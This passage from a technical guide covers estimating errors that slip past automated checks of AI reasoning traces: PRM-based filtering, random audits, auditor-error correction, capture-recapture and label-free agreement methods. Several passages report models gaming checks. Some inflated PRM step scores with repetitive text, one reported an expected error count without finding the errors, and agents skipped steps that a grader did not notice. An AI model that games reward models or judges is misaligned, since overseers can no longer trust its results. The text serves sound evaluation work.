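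In a sample of 2,000 responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a Claude model judged that 26.3% of the right answers had flawed reasoning. PROF discarded the half of the right answers with the lowest PRM scores, which removed 65.9% of the flawed traces. Random discarding would have removed 50%, so using the PRM scores added about 16 percentage points. About 18% of the traces that PROF kept were still flawed (0.263 × 0.341/0.5).

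The table gives accuracy after training, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Answer reward only | PRM score added to the reward | PROF, wrong answers kept at random | PROF, wrong answers also filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

All three models did worse when the PRM score was added to the reward than when it was left out. Their responses became long and repetitive, which raised the average step score, as restatements did in "Process reward models". PROF is less vulnerable to this because a higher step score makes an attempt more likely to pass the filter but doesn't increase its reward. Filtering wrong answers as well as correct ones helped the larger Qwen model but made Llama do worse than with the answer reward alone.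 The PRM was built on Qwen models, so its scores for Llama's wrong answers may have been less reliable.

PROF also slightly reduced hidden errors. On the test problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found flawed reasoning behind 6% of the correct answers from the model trained with PROF, compared with 8% for the model trained on the answer reward alone. Claude's own mistakes could account for part of this 2-point difference. PROF can't remove flawed traces that the PRM scores highly. These pass both the answer matcher and the filter, and training then makes similar traces more likely.

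## Estimating the errors that no check caught

A developer can't count residual failures directly but can estimate their number. The most reliable method is to have people recheck a random sample of the accepted traces. With less work, the developer can infer the number from planted errors, from the overlap between the errors two reviewers find, or from how often the checks agree, but these methods all require stronger assumptions.

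### Auditing accepted traces at random

Suppose a stack of checks has accepted 10,000 traces. The developer draws 300 at random, and experts find no fault in any. If a share r of the accepted traces were faulty, the chance of drawing 300 sound ones would be about (1 − r)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when r is 1%, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of the accepted traces, or 100, are faulty. When experts find no faults in a sample of n traces, the 95% upper bound is roughly 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 audits with no faults. If the experts had found three faulty traces in 300, the estimate would be 1%, with a 95% interval from 0.2% to 2.9%.

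These conclusions depend on random selection. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) points out that without it, labels on some outputs put no limit on the error rate of the rest. If the developer had picked the 300 sound traces by hand, their labels would show only that at least 3% of the 10,000 are sound. A common form of this mistake is to audit only the traces on which judges disagreed, which leaves out every error that all the judges accepted.

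An audit of accepted traces gives the residue, but calculating the stack's miss rate also requires a sample of rejected traces. Suppose the stack rejected 1,000 traces and an audit suggests that 80% of them, or 800, were faulty. If 100 of the accepted traces are also faulty, the stack missed 100 of 900 faulty traces, or about 11%. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a guide to using AI-labelled data in statistics, recommends sampling both flagged and unflagged items for this reason. False alarms are easy to measure because the flagged group is small. Misses are scattered through the much larger unflagged group, so the guide focuses the audit of that group on places where misses are likely.

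### Sampling more heavily where faults are likelier

Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 accepted traces passed only after several attempts, which makes them more suspect. The developer audits 150 of these and 150 of the other 9,000, and finds 15 faulty traces in the suspect group and 3 in the other. That is 6% of the audited traces, but it overstates the faulty share of all accepted traces because the audit sampled the suspect group much more heavily. Each audited trace represents about 6.7 accepted traces in the suspect group and 60 in the other. The estimate is therefore 15 × 6.7 + 3 × 60, or about 280 faulty traces, which is 2.8% of those accepted.

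Splitting the audit equally between the two groups gives a standard error of 1.06 percentage points, slightly worse than the 0.95 points from drawing all 300 traces at random, because nearly two thirds of the estimated faults are in the large group. The best split allocates audits in proportion to each group's size times the standard deviation of its labels. It puts 58 audits in the suspect group and 242 in the other, but lowers the standard error only to 0.90. Choi and colleagues found something similar when they used 200 labels to estimate GPT-5.5's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. They grouped the answers by the model's stated confidence. Labeling equal numbers from each group gave a typical error of 4.56 points, compared with 2.46 for numbers proportional to group size and 2.41 for the theoretically best split. The model's confidence didn't have to be accurate, because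 the method uses it only to form the groups.

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives each item an audit probability that rises with the estimated uncertainty of its label. An audited item with a 2% chance of selection counts 50 times. Every item must have some chance of selection, because weighting cannot make up for a kind of trace that the audit never samples. The method does not assume that the AI judges are accurate or err independently. A developer can also check the results after every label and stop once the interval is narrow enough, whereas an ordinary interval loses its guarantee under that kind of stopping. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, the method needed about 870 human labels to reach an interval 10 points wide, compared with about 1,100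 for the best alternative.

The developer also needs a way to tell which accepted traces are suspect. Gorbett and colleagues took the claims that two probes had both accepted and ranked them by how close the less certain probe was to rejecting them. Of the 10% closest to rejection, 23% were false, compared with 10% of all the jointly accepted claims.

Reviewing suspect traces also removes errors, and *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives the effect on what remains. If a share f of answers is wrong, and reviewers read a share b of all answers and thereby catch a share R of the errors, then

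faulty share of the unreviewed answers = f(1 − R)/(1 − b).

If 10% of all answers are wrong, and a review of 20% of the answers catches 60% of the errors, then 5% of the unreviewed answers are wrong. But to use this formula, the developer has to know f and R, which again requires labeling some of the unreviewed answers.

### Correcting for an imperfect auditor

Auditors make mistakes too, especially when they are AI models. An auditor's sensitivity is the share of faulty traces that it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound traces that it accepts. (Papers on judge models often define sensitivity for correct answers instead, which swaps the two.) If a share f of the traces is faulty,

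flagged share = f × sensitivity + (1 − f) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for f gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

f = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose an auditor with 60% sensitivity and 97% specificity flags 8% of the accepted traces. The estimated share of faulty traces is then (0.08 − 0.03)/(0.60 − 0.03), or about 8.8%. Of 1,000 accepted traces, about 88 would be faulty, and the auditor would flag 53 of those plus 27 sound ones, 80 in total. The corrected figure is close to the raw 8% only because the 35 missed faults and 27 false alarms nearly cancel.

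When faults are rare, small errors in the specificity change the estimate a lot. A specificity of 95% would give an estimate of 5.5%, and 99% would give 11.9%. When the auditor flags fewer traces than its false alarm rate predicts, the formula gives a negative number. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers raise similar points, and it set negative results to zero. A zero produced this way isn't evidence that there are no faults.

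The interval around the estimate has to include uncertainty about the auditor. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* derives the approximate variance, which in the terms used here is

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − f)² · Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + f² · Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²,

where p is the flagged share among n audited traces, Se is the sensitivity measured on m₁ faulty traces, and Sp is the specificity measured on m₀ sound ones. In the example, with 1,000 audited traces and 100 human-labelled traces of each kind, the 95% interval runs from about 2.5% to 15%. Nearly three quarters of the variance comes from the specificity, so more labelled sound traces would help most.

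Using the same 200 human labels for a direct random audit would give a narrower interval, from about 5% to 13%. Choi and colleagues compared the two approaches on MMLU-Pro for 56 pairs of models, in which one model checked the other's answers. The AI auditor reduced the number of human labels needed in only 6 of the 56 pairs, and in none on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark with images. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but calibrating it would take four times as many human labels as a direct audit. The comparison also understates the human work that the AI auditor requires, because it leaves out finding faulty examples. When 8.8% of traces are faulty, people have to read more than 1,100 to find 100 faulty ones.

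An insensitive auditor makes the true error rate harder to estimate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that caught about a fifth of the known kinds of defect in AI agents handling customers' transactions. With such a judge, a flagged share near zero is almost no evidence about the true defect rate, and a flagged share of 10% could correspond to a true rate of 29% to 56%. The paper presents that range only as an illustration, because the judge's specificity was not measured and its sensitivity was measured per kind of defect, not per conversation turn.

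Sensitivity can also be much lower on residual failures than on ordinary faults. In the earlier example with easy and hard faults, a judge caught 90% of all faults but only 32% of those that a similar judge had missed. Suppose this judge audits accepted traces and flags 5% of them, with a specificity of 97%. The corrected estimate of faulty traces is 2.3% if the developer uses the 90% sensitivity, but 6.9% with the appropriate 32%. The developer therefore has to measure sensitivity on faults that have already passed the stack, and these faults are the hardest to collect.

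The correction can overshoot. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), an automatic scorer measured a difference of 11.3 percentage points between two test conditions. The correction reduced this to 3.2, while the study's main rater, another language model, had found 7.0. The study also warns against treating a sensitivity of 100% in a small sample as certain, and instead uses a statistical prior that allows for misses the sample did not contain.

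*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes an alternative for when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, which makes the division unstable. In this method, called prediction-powered inference, people label a random subset of the traces that the judge has rated. The estimate is

share faulty in the subset + λ × (share flagged in all traces − share flagged in the subset),

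with λ chosen to minimise the variance. If the judge's flags carry no information, λ goes to about zero and only the human audit remains.

Human auditors aren't a fixed standard either. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited clinical notes written by three commercial AI products. Using the same model and evidence, the AI reviewer confirmed 9.3% of the suspected errors under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. A physician who then judged a blinded sample upheld 20 of 21 confirmed errors, but also considered all nine rejected candidates to be genuine errors. Those nine came from candidates that the reviewers had rated as important, so they don't represent all rejections. Still, a difference as large as the one between the two instructions can easily outweigh the sampling error, so a developer should settle the definition of a fault before the audit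 starts.

### Planted and natural errors

Developers often plant errors to measure sensitivity, since they then know which traces are faulty. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* plants errors because no labelled collection of natural errors in security reasoning exists. But the measured sensitivity depends on the mix of planted errors, and natural errors may have a different mix or be harder to detect.

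*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted faults in records of AI agents doing clinical tasks. The benchmark's own grader caught 91% of them, a rule-based checker 71% and a majority of judge models 87%. No planted fault escaped all three, so the joint miss rate was zero. But the grader accepted all 38 records in which the agent had skipped a laboratory check. Among 587 unmodified runs that the grader had accepted, the rule-based checker flagged nine, or 1.5%, and all nine had this fault. The agent had correctly placed no order but had never looked up the result that justified the decision. The grader's 91% detection rate therefore mostly reflects how many faults of other kinds the researchers planted. The joint miss rate of zero also applies only to the kinds of fault they planted.

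*More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026) repeated a planted-error test on natural errors. A judge reviewed an AI agent's planned actions before the agent carried them out. Reviewing three steps at a time instead of one raised the share of natural errors caught by 9.7 percentage points in one set of 31 cases and by 7.1 in another of 99. The share of planted errors caught also rose, but the intervals for both natural-error results include zero.

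The checker also must not be told how many errors to expect, because it may report that number without finding more errors. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) gave models the number of errors in a text. GPT-5.4's score for reporting the right number rose from 0.58 to 0.99, but its score for describing the right errors stayed at 0.20.

Planted errors are therefore best for comparing checks on one kind of error at a time. To estimate an overall miss rate, the developer has to weight the results by how common each kind is in real traces. These weights can matter a lot, since Alharbi's two reviewers found none of the planted errors of one kind but some of other kinds. The developer can estimate the weights from a random audit, but only for kinds of error common enough to appear in it.

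### Capture-recapture

Two reviewers who search the same work separately provide another estimate. Suppose the work contains e errors. One reviewer finds each error with probability p and the other with probability q, and whether one finds an error doesn't affect the other. The first then finds about a = pe errors and the second about b = qe, and about c = pqe errors are on both lists. So

ab/c ≈ (pe × qe)/(pqe) = e.

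If two proofreaders find a and b errors, and c of those errors are on both lists, then they have missed about (a − c)(b − c)/c errors. For example, if they find 40 and 30 errors, with 20 on both lists, they have found 50 different errors and missed about 10, so the text has about 60 in total.

The calculation is called capture-recapture because ecologists use it to estimate animal populations. They mark some animals, release them and count how many turn up in a second catch. George Pólya suggested it for proofreading in the 1970s. *Cardinalities in proofreading* (Klazar, 2026) proves that the estimate is usually close when the text contains many errors and the readers are independent. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026) traces its use in software inspection to Eick and others, who applied it in 1992 to 13 review sessions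 where the true number of defects was unknown. Briand and others later tested such estimates on four requirements documents, after putting 15 to 29 known defects back into each.

Song's study of cross-model review, described in "How far real checks make the same errors", also used a known number of planted errors. Song doesn't apply capture-recapture, so the following calculation is new and uses only the published counts. Claude found 56 of the planted errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both models found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85.

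| | Capture-recapture estimate | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in all | 56 × 64/35 = 102 | 150 |
| Errors neither reviewer found | 17 | 65 |

The estimate misses nearly three quarters of the unseen errors. The usual 95% interval for the total, from 88 to 115, is well below 150 because it allows for chance but not for reviewers that tend to find the same errors. A third review, by Gemini 2.5 Pro, added only two errors to the 85, which a developer might take as a sign that few were left and that the estimate was right.

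Positive error correlation explains the whole shortfall. If the two reviewers had been independent, both would have caught about 24 of the same errors (56 × 64/150). They actually shared 35, which is 1.46 times as many, so the estimate is too low by the same factor. By the joint-miss formula, this overlap corresponds to φ = 0.31. A developer can put an assumed φ into the calculation, but the result is very sensitive to that assumption. The table uses the same three counts throughout.

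| Assumed φ | Estimated errors that neither reviewer found |
|---|---|
| 0 | 17 |
| 0.1 | 26 |
| 0.2 | 39 |
| 0.3 | 62 |
| 0.4 | 109 |
| 0.5 | 268 |

Measuring φ requires labeling errors that both reviewers missed, which the method was meant to avoid. The φ values in the table are all plausible, since pairs of judge models in earlier sections had correlations between 0.2 and 0.6.

The estimate can also be much closer to the true number. Song had the same two models look for errors in analyses of 12 news articles, in which fact-checkers had identified 43 errors. Over three reviews each, Claude found 24 and GPT-5.4 found 33, with 20 on both lists, so together they found 37. Capture-recapture gives a total of about 40, which implies that both models missed about 3 errors, when they had actually missed 6. The error correlation was lower here, at 0.18, and the models had found a larger share of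 the errors, which left fewer to estimate.

False alarms have the opposite effect and raise the estimate. They make the two lists longer but rarely appear on both, so they increase a and b more than c. Takamatsu and colleagues show that if one list is complete and correct, the estimate equals the true number divided by the other list's precision, the share of its entries that are correct. They studied a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis with about 175,000 files, which volunteers were trying to shorten. A text search for places where one file uses another's definitions had a precision of 81.8%, and the estimate was 1.22 times the true number.

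Song's calculation above avoided this problem because it counted only findings that matched a planted error, but developers have no list of planted errors in actual use. On average, about 30% of the two models' findings matched a planted error, so the models would have reported roughly 180 and 230 findings in total. Counting all of them would raise the estimate from 102 errors to around 1,200 if the models had no unmatched findings in common. Some unmatched findings may have been real defects that Song hadn't planted, but a developer would need people to confirm the findings before counting them. Without that confirmation, the two biases may cancel and give a plausible number by accident.

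Checks that look for different things cause a similar overestimate. An answer matcher finds wrong answers and a PRM finds bad steps, so their overlap may be small even if few errors remain. If neither check can detect some kind of error, the number of those errors doesn't affect a, b or c.

### The consistency floor

Contradictions can prove, without any labels, that two checks share an error. Gorbett and colleagues give each model a claim and its opposite separately, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim, even if we don't know which one it is. The share of claim pairs on which this happens is the consistency floor, a lower bound on how often the two models accept the same false claim.

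Their worked example has 100 such pairs. Both models accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of the 10 they also accept the true claim, so a developer without labels can be certain of 6 shared errors. In the other 4 they reject the true claim, so their answers are consistent and the developer cannot distinguish them from correct answers.

No analysis of the same verdicts can find those 4. If the true and false claims in each pair were swapped, the verdicts would stay the same, but the shared errors would become shared correct answers. The verdicts still give an upper bound on the rate of shared errors, which is the share of pairs with a claim that both models accept. In the experiments, the median upper bound for the models' own answers was 71% to 94%, depending on the dataset, while the actual rate of shared errors was 2% to 33%.

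The floor accounted for 71% to 98% of these errors in the models' own answers, partly because the models tended to answer "yes" to everything. After a correction for that tendency, the range was 30% to 78%. Probes trained on both claims of each pair seldom gave contradictory answers, and on one dataset the floor accounted for only 5% of their shared errors. Training checks to be consistent can therefore lower the floor without making the checks more accurate, so a falling floor isn't evidence of fewer residual failures.

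A developer could apply the idea to reasoning by asking two judges whether a step is correct and, in a separate call, whether it contains an error. Gorbett and colleagues tested only short claims with ready-made opposites. They warn that the bound fails if a pair contains two true or two false claims, which could easily happen when a model writes the opposites.

### Inferring error rates from agreement

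Other methods estimate every judge's error rates from unlabelled verdicts. Dawid and Skene published the best-known one in 1979. It treats the correct verdict on each trace as unknown and gives each judge a sensitivity and a specificity. A common way to fit it starts by treating the majority verdict as correct. The program calculates each judge's error rates against those verdicts, then uses the rates to recalculate how likely each trace is to be faulty, giving more weight to the better judges. It repeats these two steps until the estimates barely change.

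This can work because judges' accuracy affects how often they agree. If judge A agrees with B and with C more often than B and C agree with each other, A is probably the most accurate of the three. But this inference assumes that the judges' errors are independent given the correct verdict. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) states this assumption explicitly, then proposes models that do not require it.

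The method fails when judges share errors, because it treats agreement as evidence of correctness. Suppose 200 of 1,000 traces are faulty, and three judges all reject the same 160 of them and accept everything else. Because the votes are unanimous on every trace, the method estimates that 16% of the traces are faulty and that the judges make no errors. In fact, 20% are faulty, and each judge misses a fifth of the faulty traces.

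Knowing each judge's true error rates wouldn't solve the problem, because those rates barely constrain how often all the judges miss the same fault.

Gorbett and colleagues tested whether the method could set an upper limit on the rate of shared errors. Two models can't share more errors than the better one makes, so the researchers used the lower of the two estimated error rates as the limit. For the models' own answers, the measured rate of shared errors exceeded this limit in 132 of 379 comparisons. On a dataset of film reviews, it did so in 51 of 78.

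More unlabelled traces don't remove the error. *AGORA* (2026) proves that when quality varies continuously instead of falling into fixed classes, the method has a minimum loss that no amount of data eliminates. Measures of doubt based on votes have the same weakness. Vote entropy, one such measure, is zero whenever a panel is unanimous, even if the panel is wrong (*Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, 2026). A model that allows for dependence between judges can do better if its assumptions are right, but the votes can't confirm those assumptions for an error that every judge makes. Afrin and Shihab prove the same for scores.

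### A procedure for estimating residual failures

A random audit should provide the main estimate, and the other methods should help choose the sample or check the result. A developer could proceed as follows.

1. **Record every verdict separately.** The log should contain each check's score or verdict, any failure to return one, the number of attempts, and the versions of the model and the checks. It should also give each trace's probability of selection for the audit, since the developer can't reweight the results without it.
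2. **Define a fault in writing.** The definition has to settle cases such as a missing justification, or a false step that the model later corrects.
3. **Draw the sample.** Most of it should come from all accepted traces at random. The developer can add traces that needed several attempts or barely passed a check, plus some rejected traces if the miss rate is also of interest. Reviewers should receive them in mixed order without the checks' verdicts.
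4. **Have two people read part of the sample independently.** Their disagreements show how much the estimate depends on the reviewer.
5. **Describe each fault found.** Wang and colleagues record where an error entered, how it spread, whether anything in the record contradicted it, whether anyone noticed or responded, and which control could have caught it. These descriptions also suggest which errors to plant in the next test.

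The report should give the faulty share of accepted traces with a 95% interval. If reviewers find 6 faulty traces in a random sample of 600, the estimate is 1.0%, with an interval from 0.4% to 2.2%. Among 20,000 accepted traces, that is between about 75 and 430 residual failures. If some traces were more likely to be sampled than others, the interval has to take the weights into account. A developer who stops sampling as soon as the result is precise enough needs the kind of interval that Gao and colleagues provide. If reviewers find no faults, the report should give the upper bound as well as the rate of zero.

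Reports should give uncorrected figures before corrected ones. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents stay within their permitted limits, first reports the violations that a program verified and the estimate uncorrected for the judge's errors. It then gives the corrected figure as a sensitivity analysis. A report on residual failures could do the same and add the consistency floor as a minimum for shared errors. It should include a capture-recapture estimate only if people have confirmed the findings, and should show how that estimate changes over a range of assumed correlations. The developer should repeat the audit after any change to the model, the tasks or the checks.
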